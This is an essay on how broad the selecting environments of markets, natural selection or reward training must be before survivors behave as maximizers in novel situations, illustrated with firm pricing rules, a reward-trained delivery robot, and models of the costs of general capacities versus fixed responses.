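# How broad must selection be before its products behave well in new situations?

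## What does selection tell us about a survivor, and where does that knowledge stop?

Selection is any process that keeps or strengthens what scores well and drops what does not. Market competition does this to firms, natural selection does it to organisms, and training by reward does it to the habits of animals and the behavior of computer programs. After enough selection, the survivors tend to act as if they were trying to score well. An observer can then treat a survivor as an as-if optimizer, which means predicting its behavior by supposing that it maximizes a stated quantity (profit, offspring, reward), whatever goes on inside it. The observer can make a decent guess about a firm's prices without knowing how its manager sets them, or about a plant's behavior without knowing whether the plant wants anything.

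But the scoring happens under particular conditions, the selecting environments, and a prediction based on it may not hold under other conditions. A firm that has survived thirty years of cheap oil has shown that it can make money when oil is cheap, which doesn't tell us how it would do if oil were expensive. One answer is that breadth, meaning the variety of the selecting environments, helps. If they varied enough, the survivors should have picked up a general ability to adapt, and the as-if prediction should hold even in environments where no selection has happened yet. It is hard to say how much variety that takes, and of what kind.

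### From lucky travelers to maximizing firms

The economic version of the argument goes back to Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). In his example, thousands of travelers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can say with certainty where the traffic will be a day later, without knowing anything about how the travelers chose. The people still driving were lucky, though onlookers may call them wise or farsighted.

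In Alchian's analogy, the travelers are firms and the gasoline is profit. Firms survive if they make money and disappear if they lose it, regardless of the reasoning behind their decisions. A firm needs positive profits, not the largest possible, and it earns them by doing better than its actual competitors, so even a firm that performs poorly can survive if its competitors are worse.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same idea. Economists were arguing over whether businessmen really do the sums that textbooks attribute to them, expanding output until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Friedman thought this was the wrong question. The leaves of a tree lie roughly as if each had worked out how to get the most sunlight given the position of its neighbors, and an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas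 for the paths of the balls. Leaves do no geometry and the player may do very little, but assuming that they do predicts their behavior well. Friedman thought the same was true of firms. Whether a firm acts from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot," it prospers and gains resources to expand when its behavior happens to match what an informed maximizer would do. Otherwise it shrinks, unless someone outside keeps paying for it. On this view, the maximizing hypothesis summarizes what a firm must do to survive.

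*A Tale of Two Classics*, an essay on Friedman's argument, points out that his three examples involve three different processes: genetic evolution for the leaves, individual learning for the billiard player, and cultural evolution for the firms. Part of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on which process does the selecting.

Alchian and Friedman differ, though, on what selection produces, as Barnett and Levinthal (2017) point out in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*. For Alchian, survivors are better than their rivals, while for Friedman they are optimizers. Friedman's conclusion follows from Alchian's only if the best behavior was among those available and selection ran long enough, and cleanly enough, to find it.

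Luck alone can produce long-lived survivors. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off for a coin-tossing game that requires no skill. They toss once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, around a hundred pairs are still playing. If the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs are still playing after a thousand years. So a company's survival for a hundred years is not, by itself, evidence that the company is good at anything. One would also have to know how many companies started and how often each of them risked its existence.

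### What selection needs in order to produce maximizers

Friedman made the selection argument in about a paragraph, and Winter (1964) examined it in a doctoral dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. Winter used simple formal models of an industry under selection to study the conditions under which an evolutionary process among firms would lead to the outcome predicted by the theory of profit maximization. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, reports that Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to assumptions on several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

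Selection makes a profitable behavior more common only under certain assumptions. Suppose a firm sets its price by tossing a coin, gets it right one year and doubles in size. If it tosses the coin again the next year, selection has enlarged the firm without making the good price more common, because the behavior didn't persist. Or suppose the owners of a well-run firm spend its profits instead of reinvesting them. The firm survives, but it takes no business from its badly run competitors, so they survive too. And a behavior that nobody has tried cannot spread, however profitable it would be.

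Even when these conditions hold, maximizers may lose. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when firms have market power, a firm can give up some of its own profit and hurt its profit-maximizing rivals more than itself. Because selection depends on relative standing, the spiteful firm can outlast the maximizers. Selection can also go wrong when luck persists. Barnett and Levinthal describe a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill plus a random term that carries over from year to year and is occasionally enormous. Over time, outstanding results come increasingly from the random term, and selection can end up working against the most skilled firms.

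Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, revisited Winter's critique in light of later evolutionary theory and added that the meaning of "maximize" in an evolutionary setting is neither obvious nor straightforward. A firm maximizing profit this quarter would act differently from one maximizing profit over thirty years, and "the best available action" depends on which actions one counts as available. If an observer may choose the quantity after seeing the behavior, almost anything can be described as maximizing something, so a prediction of maximization has content only when someone states the quantity in advance.

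These objections concern how well selection works in its own environments. Even if we waive them all and grant that the survivors did exactly what a maximizer would have done in every situation they have been through, selection has another limit. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, describe a firm by its capabilities, its decision rules and its ways of searching for better ones. Their chapter on static selection equilibrium, the resting point that selection reaches when conditions hold still, points out that a historical process never tests everything a set of rules implies. It tests what the rules do in the conditions that actually come up, and it tests that thoroughly only where the conditions last or recur. What the same rules would do in other conditions has had no effect on who survived, so there is no reason to expect survivors to suit novel conditions.

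Friedman's essay treats the range over which a hypothesis works as part of the hypothesis. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. To predict how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect retail prices, he would treat cigarette makers as perfect competitors, firms too small to influence the market price. That assumption would have failed under the price controls of the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have cut production, but the cigarette makers increased it considerably. Friedman attributes this to each firm's wish to keep its market share and the value of its brand, partly at the government's expense through the tax on excess profits. The firms may still have been maximizing profit over a longer horizon. Even so, an as-if description can be right about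 one change in conditions and wrong about another for the same firms. Friedman's selection argument gives no way to tell which changes' effects such a description will predict correctly.

### Two pricing rules

To see exactly where this knowledge stops, suppose a firm can sell 100 − *p* units of its product at price *p*. Each unit costs *c* to make, so profit is (*p* − *c*)(100 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 50 + *c*/2. Throughout the industry's history, the unit cost has been 20, 30 or 40.

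Some firms charge 50 plus half the unit cost. Others keep a list of prices: 60 at a cost of 20, 65 at 30, and 70 at 40. If the cost is not on the list, they leave the price unchanged. When the cost jumps from 40 to 80, the firms using the formula raise their price to 90, while the firms using the list stay at 70.

| Unit cost | Formula: price | Formula: profit | List: price | List: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
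| 20 | 60 | 1,600 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 65 | 1,225 | 65 | 1,225 |
| 40 | 70 | 900 | 70 | 900 |
| 80 (never met before) | 90 | 100 | 70 | −300 |

Until the jump, every firm in this industry maximizes profit, and you could predict their prices correctly every time by assuming that they do. After the jump, that assumption still works for the formula firms but is badly wrong for the list firms, which sell below cost.

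Could more selection have sorted them out beforehand? Let each firm's size grow every year by a factor proportional to its profit, and let *R* be the total size of the formula firms divided by that of the list firms. After *T* years,

*R*(*T*) = *R*(0) × [profit of formula ÷ profit of list in year 1] × … × [the same ratio in year *T*].

Every ratio in the product equals 1, so *R* never changes. After a thousand years of fierce competition, the mix of firms is the same as at the start. An observer who began with even odds on whether a particular firm uses the formula or the list should still give even odds at the end. People who trust a survivor usually cite the length of its record and the harshness of the competition, but neither changes the odds here.

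Selection can even favor the firms that would do worse in new conditions. Suppose that using the formula requires spending 5 a year to keep an estimate of demand current, and that the cost stays at 40. The formula firms now earn 895 to the list firms' 900. If the two groups start at equal size, after 500 years the formula firms are about a sixteenth the size of the list firms. Selection has worked against an expense that brought in nothing while the cost was 40, but that the firms would need when the cost reached 80.

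A new cost hardly matters if it falls between familiar ones. At a cost of 35, for example, the best price is 67.5, for a profit of about 1,056, and a list firm that stays at 65 or 70 still makes 1,050. A cost far outside the familiar ones is ruinous, so we need to specify how a new cost differs from them and by how much.

### The population and the survivor

After the jump to 80, an economist might correctly predict that the industry will soon consist of firms that charge about 90. This does not vindicate the maximizing hypothesis, because the prediction is about the population and comes true only because the list firms go under. It would be wrong to predict that a given list firm will raise its price to 90, and that firm's creditors care about this second prediction.

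Alchian distinguished changes in a population from changes in its members. If the gasoline moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveler has changed course, because some who were stranded can drive again and others run out of fuel. He wrote that his forecast does not claim that any firm alters its characteristics, only that the characteristics of the set of firms will be different. In his labor market example, wages rise and every businessman, when asked, denies adjusting his workforce. They may all be telling the truth, because firms that already used less labor for each unit of capital now have lower relative costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labor.

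So the population prediction can hold while the prediction about the individual survivor fails for most individuals. The population prediction also requires leftover variety, which past selection can use up. In the gasoline example, somebody has to be on the road to which the gasoline moves. In the version of the pricing story with upkeep, five more centuries at a cost of 40 would nearly wipe out the formula firms, leaving hardly any firms fit to take over when the jump came.

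For many purposes, only the prediction about the survivor itself is useful. A bank lending to one company, or a hospital relying on one trained machine, isn't helped by knowing that better ones will replace it later.

### The reply from breadth

The natural reply is that the industry in the example had an unusually sheltered history, because its firms only ever faced three costs. If the cost varied widely, the list firms would either go bankrupt or write longer and longer lists, while the formula firms would carry on with one line of arithmetic. A list is a set of fixed responses, each tied to one recognized situation, with no rule for others. The formula is a simple example of a general capacity, a method that works out a suitable behavior from information about the present situation. Greater variety requires more fixed responses, so it should favor general capacities, which also apply to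 situations outside past experience.

Alchian gave reasons to doubt that survivors can always fall back on trial and error or on copying whoever is doing well. Trial and error improves matters only if a survivor can compare the results of different actions. When the environment changes between trials, it can no longer make that comparison and can learn only whether it is still in business. A survivor that copies others adopts rules that worked under the old conditions, and its success may depend on dropping them at the right moment. A capacity that helps in a new situation therefore has to use information about that situation before losses mount.

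The strongest form of the reply is that, with enough variety of the right kind, a survivor in a new situation will do nearly as well as a maximizer with the same information. This is true only if five conditions hold, and we can check each one separately.

1. The selecting environments differ so much that no affordable stock of fixed responses scores well across them. One can test this by pricing the stock: how many responses it would need, and what it costs to keep them.
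2. A general capacity is among the candidates, and it costs less to run than it earns. Otherwise selection has nothing to promote, or removes it as it removed the formula firms.
3. Selection does promote it, in preference to a longer list or to a method that leans on some feature all the selecting environments happened to share. The test is to put survivors into environments that played no part in their selection.
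4. The new situation supplies the information that the method uses, and that information bears on success in the way it used to.
5. The capacity still serves the quantity that selection scored. The alternative is a proxy goal, something that merely went together with success during selection and that the survivor now pursues in its place, perhaps with great skill.

The formula firms show how the first three steps of the chain can hold while the fourth fails. Their formula works for any cost from 0 to 100, but it assumes the old demand curve. If demand grows to 200 − *p* while the cost is 40, the best price is 120, for a profit of 6,400. The formula firms keep charging 70 and make 3,900. Because this is more than they ever made before, they can't tell from their accounts that anything is wrong. The as-if prediction of their price is off by 50.

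## What makes a set of environments broad, and a situation novel?

The reply from breadth depends on how much the selecting environments differ, and they can differ a lot in some ways and little in others. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot by reward over thousands of deliveries, strengthening whatever behavior gets parcels to the right doors quickly and without accidents. One version trains in 400 towns, all on the same dry plain. Each town has its own street map, but no street has a grade above 2 percent, it never snows, cars drive on the right and customers pay for speed. A second version trains in only 12 towns, which the company chose because they differ from each other. Some are flat and some have streets with a 10 percent grade. Some get snow. Cars drive on the left in five of them, and in three the main customer is a pottery, which pays for unbroken parcels regardless of when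 they arrive.

The first set is larger but narrower than the second. The first robot will probably do better in another town on the plain, since it has handled far more street layouts. Most people would still pick the second robot for a mountain town in January.

### Number, range, independence, structure and pace

The number of environments is the easiest measure of breadth to report, but often the least informative. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review research on whether programs trained by reward can cope with environments they did not train in. They call the settings that determine an environment its context. For the robot, the context might include the street map, steepest grade, surface and side of the road. In Procgen, a suite of video games used for such tests, the context is just a random number from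 which the computer builds a level. Programs usually train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range the generator can build. Researchers know how many levels a program trained on, but they can't tell how those levels differed without examining the generator, so it is hard to learn from the test which kinds of difference the program can handle.

Range is how far each feature varies, such as grades of up to 2 percent or up to 10 percent. Independence is whether each feature varies regardless of the values of the others. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a program that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. It trains on the full range of each, but never on low friction and low gravity together.

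The second robot could have the same gap. Suppose that its steep towns are all dry and its snowy towns all flat, and that it must always be able to stop within half a meter. If μ is the grip of the surface and *s* the downhill grade, its top safe speed in meters per second is roughly

*v* = √(9.8 × (μ − *s*)).

The safe speed is 2.8 meters per second on dry, flat pavement, where the grip is 0.8. It falls to 2.62 on a dry 10 percent hill and to 1.4 on flat snow, where the grip is 0.2. A robot that has learned to subtract 0.18 for the hill and 1.4 for the snow, instead of using the formula, would drive at exactly the right speed on all three surfaces. On a snowy hill it would subtract both and drive at 1.22, when the safe speed is 0.99, and it would need 76 centimeters to stop. The two methods would have been indistinguishable in training, just as the formula firms and the list firms were indistinguishable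 in the market before the cost jumped to 80.

Environments can also differ in causal structure, meaning what leads to what. On the plain, hurrying always raises the robot's pay, but in a pottery town, hurrying over cobbles breaks the plates and lowers it. The robot would never learn that hurrying can lower its pay from a thousand more towns on the plain, whatever their street maps.

The last kind of breadth is the time scale on which conditions change. In the formal definition that Kirk and colleagues use, the context stays the same for a whole episode, which for the robot could be one delivery. A robot trained that way may have had plenty of practice on both snow and dry pavement without ever being out when the snow started. Desmond's *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity* compares two environments with the same average temperature, one that changes slowly over many generations and one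 with strong seasons within each lifetime, and different organisms do best in each. Conditions can even change too fast for their variety to matter. Bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies, put up defenses when predators are about, but if the predators come and go faster than the defenses can go up, the change is effectively noise to them.

Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau measure environmental variety by its Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of conditions an organism can detect and with how evenly they occur. They explore the hypothesis that adaptability is greatest at an intermediate level of entropy. But entropy doesn't measure how far apart the conditions are, so it can't describe breadth on its own. For example, ten equally common street grades have the same entropy whether the steepest is 2 percent or 20 percent.

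Entropy also doesn't depend on what is at stake. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, by Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, uses a measure that does. It models a jellyfish that can either flee or stay put, and defines the complexity of its environment as the loss from a needless flight times how often predators are absent, divided by the loss from missing a predator times how often one is present. Suppose predators are present a fifth of the time, and the loss is 40 for missing one and 5 for a needless flight. Complexity is then (5 × 0.8) ÷ (40 × 0.2), or 0.5. If the loss from a needless flight is only 0.5, complexity drops to 0.05, even though predators come and go just as before, because a jellyfish that always flees now loses very little by it. By this measure, 400 towns with differently colored front doors are no more complex than one, because the color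 makes no difference to what the robot should do.

### Four grades of novelty

A situation can be new in ways that match these kinds of breadth.

| Grade | What is new | Example for the second robot | Breadth that bears on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw | Another sample from the same source | A 13th town, picked in the same way | Number of environments |
| New combination | Familiar parts, together for the first time | A snowy hill | Independence of features |
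| New range | Values beyond those met | A 20 percent grade | Range of each feature |
| New structure | Different causes or payoffs | A customer who pays by the hour | Differences of causal structure |

Time scale has no row of its own because it affects all four rows. A snowy hill is a harder problem for a robot if the snow starts when the robot is halfway down than if the robot can look the hill over before setting out.

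The grades run roughly from easy to hard, though the order isn't strict. On a dry 20 percent slope, the subtracting robot would take off 0.36 and drive at 2.44, when the safe speed is 2.42, so the new range does no harm. On a snowy 20 percent slope, the same subtraction gives 1.04, but the robot can't stop at all, because the slope pulls it down as hard as its brakes hold it back. Kirk and colleagues point out that there is no general reason to expect correct behavior at values that training never included. When a program does get them right, it relies on something besides the training examples: assumptions its designers built in, knowledge from elsewhere, or adjustment on the spot.

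A situation's grade also depends on how one defines the source. A mountain town lies outside "towns on the plain" but is an ordinary draw from "towns in this country". Engineers use this in domain randomization, where they train a robot in simulations whose physical or visual properties vary at random. They hope to vary these properties widely enough that the real world falls within the range. When this works, it is because they have widened the source so that what would have been a new range is now a new draw or a new combination, not because the robot has become better at handling new ranges.

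Widening the familiar range enough to cover new situations gets harder as the number of features grows. Suppose 20 features of a town matter and they vary independently. If a new town has a 95 percent chance of falling inside the familiar range on each feature, its chance of falling inside on all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Nearly two in three new towns would therefore fall outside the familiar range on at least one feature.

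### A varied set is also one environment

A skeptic can accept all these distinctions and still deny that breadth helps a survivor behave well in new situations. The skeptic would say that the twelve towns, each with its share of the deliveries, form one training region, and that selection favors whatever does best with that region's slopes, snow and proportion of potteries. The robot has then adapted to a single environment, though a more complicated one than a single town.

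In the mathematics of training, this is literally true. Kirk and colleagues write a whole collection of tasks as one decision problem, in which chance picks the context at the start. The score to maximize is an average over contexts,

Σ *p*(*c*) × (score in context *c*),

where *p*(*c*) is how often context *c* comes up. The best behavior therefore depends on the proportions as well as on the list of contexts. If one delivery in a hundred carries plates, a robot that treats every parcel as unbreakable gives up little. If half of them do, it does badly.

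Some philosophers of biology have reached a similar view in a different way. As Jeler (2024) explains in *Environments, Populations, and Natural Selection*, Robert Brandon counts an area as one selective environment if the competing types keep about the same relative fitness throughout it. Suppose that moths fly freely about a wood with two kinds of tree, and birds eat those that don't match the bark. Every moth meets both kinds of tree in about the same proportion, so the wood is uniform for purposes of selection. If each moth spent its whole life on one kind of tree, Brandon would say that there were two selective environments, with a separate process of selection in each. By analogy, a robot that works in all 12 towns faces one varied environment. If each town instead had its own fleet that never left, there would be 12 uniform environments, and the company could end up with 12 specialized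 types of robot and none that works well in every town.

Roberta Millstein disputes Brandon's scheme. She argues that claims about selection should refer to a population, whether or not conditions are uniform across the area it occupies. Jeler finds her arguments serious but not decisive. The skeptic's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because on either view selection took place over a particular mix of conditions.

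### Adapted to variation, or to one pattern of it?

Every environment varies, so calling a trait an adaptation to "variable" or "unpredictable" surroundings explains very little until someone names the pattern of variation. Biologists often explain traits this way, and Desmond collects examples that include sex, the ability to move, cooperation and brains. Darwin imagined one variety of wolf adapted to mountains and another to lowlands, but even "mountains" is shorthand for a pattern of changes in altitude, vegetation, prey and competitors.

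Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different bodies or behavior in different conditions. According to Desmond, the biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci insists that plasticity can be an adaptation to certain patterns of variation in space and time, but never to variation as such. An illustration in Pigliucci (2005) shows the weed *Arabidopsis thaliana* growing into a different shape under repeated mechanical disturbance. This response can help the plant against wind, rain or insects, but it gives us no reason to expect a useful response to drought.

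Desmond, building on work by Richard Levins in the 1960s, says that specifying a pattern requires knowing how badly specialists do in the wrong conditions, how common each condition is, over what distances and times conditions change, and how reliable the cues are. Desmond adds how closely the offspring's environment resembles the parents', and which features of the environment occur together. The list resembles the kinds of breadth above, but also includes cues and the harm done by mistakes.

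Changing one item can change which trait does best. In *Natural Selection, Plasticity, and the Rationale for Largest-Scale Trends*, Desmond writes that plasticity is beneficial only if conditions change within a generation, but more slowly than the organism can react, and there is a reliable cue. Under other patterns, a population may do better with a mixture of fixed types, or with individuals that develop one way or the other at random. No known trait suits every pattern. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity* points out that the pattern also affects how reliable the cues are. For example, cool weather early in the year may predict fewer plant-eating animals later, and a plant can use that cue while the two remain correlated.

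Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis is much broader. *Naturalism and teleology* (1996) states it as "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." The thesis doesn't specify a particular pattern. If cognition is for dealing with complexity in general, we should expect a thinking animal to cope in a new kind of complex environment, because that is what its mind is for. Even bacteria provide some evidence for the thesis. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, notes that microbiologists already take the number of signaling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, though the number isn't always a good guide to how complex its behavior is.

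The thesis is broader than the models behind it. Godfrey-Smith, in *Complex individuals, complex populations*, a later chapter of the same book, describes them as giving "some conditions" under which an individual should meet a complex environment with a complex response. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, observes that the book's model of plasticity treats the environment as fixed for all time, so the organism faces variation, but always in the same pattern. Such a model can show why a flexible response would evolve, but not that the response would still work under a different pattern. On this narrower question, Pigliucci's view seems safer.

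Desmond distinguishes two ways that organisms can benefit from variation in their environment. Under "selective heterogeneity", a trait spreads because a definite pattern of variation favored it. Under "radiative heterogeneity", a trait lets its owner exploit a new pattern that played no part in selecting the trait. For example, some conifer bark beetles attack in such numbers that they overcome the defenses of living trees. On one hypothesis, cooperation gave them access to food that solitary beetles couldn't reach, and no shortage of other food was needed to drive them to it. They had little competition for living trees at first, so such competition can't be what made them good at exploiting the trees. A trait can belong to both categories. Swimming helps bacteria where food is patchy, and it can also take them to places that no other organisms occupy.

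These cases show that traits can work outside the conditions that favored them, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Biologists know about the beetles because the beetles succeeded. A lineage that entered a new habitat and died out there within a season would have left little trace, so a list of successes is about as poor a guide to the odds as Borel's hundred remaining pairs of coin-tossers.

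### What carries over

Counting 12 towns as one environment, as the skeptic does, doesn't seem to tell us how the robot will do in a 13th. Kirk and colleagues describe a robot's training in simulation and its later work in the real world as two parts of one larger decision problem. Anyone can merge the old towns with the new one in the same way, so the merging isn't evidence for or against the robot doing well there. To predict how it will do, we have to ask which relations hold in both the old towns and the new one.

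The braking formula holds in every town, so a robot that has learned it can drive safely down a snowy hill even though its training included none. The objection that its training towns formed a single pattern is true here, but harmless. Yet the subtracting robot faced the same physics in the same towns and still got the snowy hill wrong. Shared structure helps only a survivor that has learned it, which is more likely if the training environments selected against the alternatives. Adding a few snowy hills to the training would have done that, but adding another thousand flat towns would not.

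The objection holds if the relation itself changes. Suppose that in all 12 towns pale ground meant snow, and the robot learned to slow down for it. In the new town the pale ground is dry limestone, and the slippery patches are black ice with a grip of 0.1. The robot slows down on the limestone but crosses the flat ice at 2.8 meters per second, so it needs four meters to stop. More snowy towns of the same kind would only have strengthened the habit. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to design collections of tasks in which success in new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them.

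A better robot might tap its brakes every few meters to measure the grip directly. It would handle snow, limestone and black ice, including surfaces it had never driven on. It would still rely on the grip being similar a meter further on, so it would fail on a street with scattered oil spills. Pigliucci's point therefore applies to general capacities too, since they also depend on some pattern. But that pattern can be one that nearly every town shares, which is enough for the reply from breadth.

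Desmond similarly argues that an animal that can respond to more features of its surroundings has some protection when the pattern of variation itself changes. A mussel responds to a fairly short list of things, such as temperature and the scent of a crab, while an octopus sees detailed images, feels textures and can learn to connect a new stimulus with danger or food. According to *Multiple routes to adaptation*, organisms often respond to new conditions in useful ways that selection never directly targeted, because development has a general ability to accommodate new inputs.

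An ability to respond is different from a trait that merely does well in many places. Desmond's example of such a trait is a large body, which can help against predators and rivals in many environments but is a disadvantage where food is scarce. That may be why large mammals on islands tend to evolve smaller bodies. A robot with very grippy tires would resemble the large animal because it would do well in all 12 towns without adjusting to any of them.

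The octopus example has limits. Desmond's larger claim, that selection should tend to ratchet up this kind of plasticity over the history of life, assumes that all life-supporting conditions are equally likely and that nothing besides selection matters. The protection also comes largely from avoiding competition by moving away or finding a different food. That may keep an animal alive, but the as-if prediction requires it to do nearly as well as a maximizer with the same information.

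The new structure may also come from the survivors themselves. Bedau describes a simulated world in which simple agents look for food that never moves or runs out. They can't sense or attack each other. But only one agent fits on each site, so each agent's moves change where the others can eat, and their moves then change its surroundings. Delivery robots would also change each other's surroundings, on a larger scale. If each of the 12 towns had only one robot, training never included a pavement with 50 of them on it, and the company will put 50 there only if the training seems to have gone well.

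## Why might varied environments favor a general capacity over fixed responses?

Even a fixed response that works perfectly takes resources to develop, store and maintain. Selection develops it through trial and error in the situation it is for. The survivor has to store it in a brain, a rulebook or a computer's memory, along with some way of recognizing when to use it. Selection then has to maintain it by weeding out variants in which it has gone wrong. Each new kind of situation adds all three requirements. A general capacity may require more resources than any one fixed response, but the survivor needs only one and can use the same method across many situations. With enough variety, a general capacity should therefore take fewer resources than a separate response for each situation.

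### The break-even point

Suppose that a survivor meets *N* situations equally often, and scores 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A full table of fixed responses is always right, but each entry subtracts 0.02 from the average score, which leaves 1 − 0.02*N*. A general rule scores 0.9 in every situation, and subtracting a fixed 0.5, however many situations there are, leaves 0.4.

| Situations | Table earns | General rule earns |
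|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Selection favors the table below 30 situations and the general rule above 30. If the rule scores *a* and costs *C*, and each entry in the table costs *d*, they break even at

*N* = (1 − *a* + *C*) ÷ *d*.

Halving the cost of an entry raises the break-even point to 60 situations, while lowering the cost of the general rule to 0.2 reduces it to 15. So we can't say how many situations are enough without knowing these costs, which are hard to measure for animals and firms.

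How often each situation comes up matters too. Suppose there are 100 situations, but ten of them make up 90 percent of the survivor's experience. A table for those ten scores 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, which easily beats the general rule. The other 90 situations are too rare to justify an entry each. A survivor could also combine a general rule with a few fixed responses, as a commuter who can read any map may still drive to work out of habit. Adding an entry raises the score in that situation from 0.9 to 1, so it is worthwhile only if the situation makes up more than a fifth of the survivor's experience.

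Selection also has to maintain each response against copying errors. Suppose that these errors break each response with probability *u* per generation. A broken response does harm only when its situation comes up, so with *N* situations it lowers its owner's score by just 1/*N*. In the standard model of a large asexual population, errors arise as fast as selection removes them once a fraction of about *uN* of the population has a broken copy of any given response. With *u* at 0.001 and 100 situations, a tenth of the population has the wrong response to any given situation. The average loss in score is also *uN*, so it grows in proportion to the number of situations, like the burden of the table in the example. An error in a general rule does harm in every situation, so selection removes it quickly.

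There is some evidence of this in the weed *Arabidopsis thaliana*. *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression* (Roberts and Josephs, 2023) combined data on gene activity from over 200 experimental treatments, such as drought and heat. Genes that were active in only a few treatments varied more from plant to plant at sites that alter the protein, and differed more from their counterparts in a related species, without stronger signs that selection had favored the changes. We'd expect this pattern if harmful mutations build up in genes that plants seldom use. But the evidence is a correlation, and laboratory treatments aren't necessarily the conditions that wild plants meet. Roberts and Josephs also note that biologists have looked for decades for evidence that plasticity reduces fitness directly, and have often found weak effects or none. For plants, keeping a rarely used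 response in working order may be a bigger problem than any direct harm from having it. *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* (2025) also treats the survival of rarely expressed traits as something that needs explaining.

Selection has to find a response only once, but the response must be stored and kept from then on. Suppose half of the 0.02 deduction for each response is for finding it, and the general rule's whole deduction is for upkeep. Once the table is complete, the deduction for each entry falls to 0.01, and the break-even point moves from 30 situations to 60. With 40 situations, the general rule is ahead at first, by 0.4 to 0.2, but the finished table beats it by 0.6 to 0.4. A longer history of selection can therefore replace a general capacity with a list of habits, if the variety stays the same. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025)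 describes a similar shift in neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. With a given number of training tasks, a network that trains for long enough goes from behaving more like a general method to behaving more like a memory of its tasks.

Losing variety can have the same effect. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained networks under a penalty on the size of their internal weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a general solution needs no larger weights as examples are added, so there should be a critical number of examples at which the two are equally efficient. When networks that had already learned the general solution were trained further on far fewer examples than that, they went back to memorizing and did badly on examples they hadn't trained on. The formula firms shrank for much the same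 reason when the cost stayed at 40.

We can't infer from this how general the winning rule is. Its score of 0.9 in the arithmetic applies only to the *N* situations that the survivor has met. For the delivery robot, slowing down on pale ground took far fewer resources than keeping a list of every slippery street. If tapping the brakes took a little time and gained nothing in the training towns, selection would have favored the robot that went by color. Pressure to economize favors whichever adequate summary of past situations uses the fewest resources, and that summary may rely on something those situations shared by accident.

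### A utility function for unknown gambles

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The person chooses the option with the highest number, or the highest average number if the outcome is uncertain. The economist Arthur Robson has asked why evolution would produce anything like a utility function instead of a list of what to choose.

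One reason is that a general capacity can take fewer resources than a list of fixed responses when there are many situations to cover. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) imagines an animal that has to choose between bundles of goods, two at a time. With *N* bundles there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so if storing the right choice for each pair takes *d* units of resources, the list takes *dN*(*N* − 1)/2. The animal could instead use a utility function, which stores one number for each bundle at *c* units each and takes a fixed *C* units for the ability to compare them, for a total of *C* + *cN*. If *c* and *d* are both 1 and *C* is 100, the list takes fewer resources up to 15 bundles and the utility function takes fewer from 16. With 100 bundles, the list takes 4,950 units and the utility function 200.

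A single number for each bundle can replace a list of comparisons because the bundles have a consistent order. If bundle A is better for the animal than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If a bundle's value depended on the alternative, the numbers could not capture every comparison and the animal would need the list. A general capacity is therefore simpler than a list of fixed responses only when the situations have something in common that it can use.

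The argument so far covers only familiar bundles. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, extends it to gambles whose odds are unknown. An individual faces a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever delivers food, say, with odds that the individual doesn't know and its ancestors may never have encountered. But a given amount of food has long produced offspring at a given rate.

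Robson shows that an individual whose utility function matches this relationship can do very well with a simple rule of thumb, which Vromen (2003) explains in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. The individual alternates between the levers and keeps a running total of the difference in utility. Once the difference passes a set threshold, the individual pulls only the lever that is ahead. The rule requires no beliefs about probabilities, and over many pulls it maximizes expected offspring whatever the odds. No table of fixed responses could match this, because there are infinitely many possible odds.

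Real animals seem to do something similar. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to learn which source was better, and came within 5 percent of the highest possible average.

Robson also proved a converse. If any rule is optimal for every possible set of odds, then this utility function is implicit in its choices. Suppose that offspring increase with the square root of food, so 25 units yield 5 offspring and 100 units yield 10. One lever always pays 25 units. The other pays 100 units with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, so it yields 10*q* offspring on average. The second lever is the better choice once *q* passes 0.5, and a rule that switched at any other point would choose wrongly for some odds. If the first lever pays 49 units instead, the rule must switch at 0.7. By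 finding the switching point for each amount of food, an observer could draw the whole curve relating food to offspring without knowing how the animal makes its choices.

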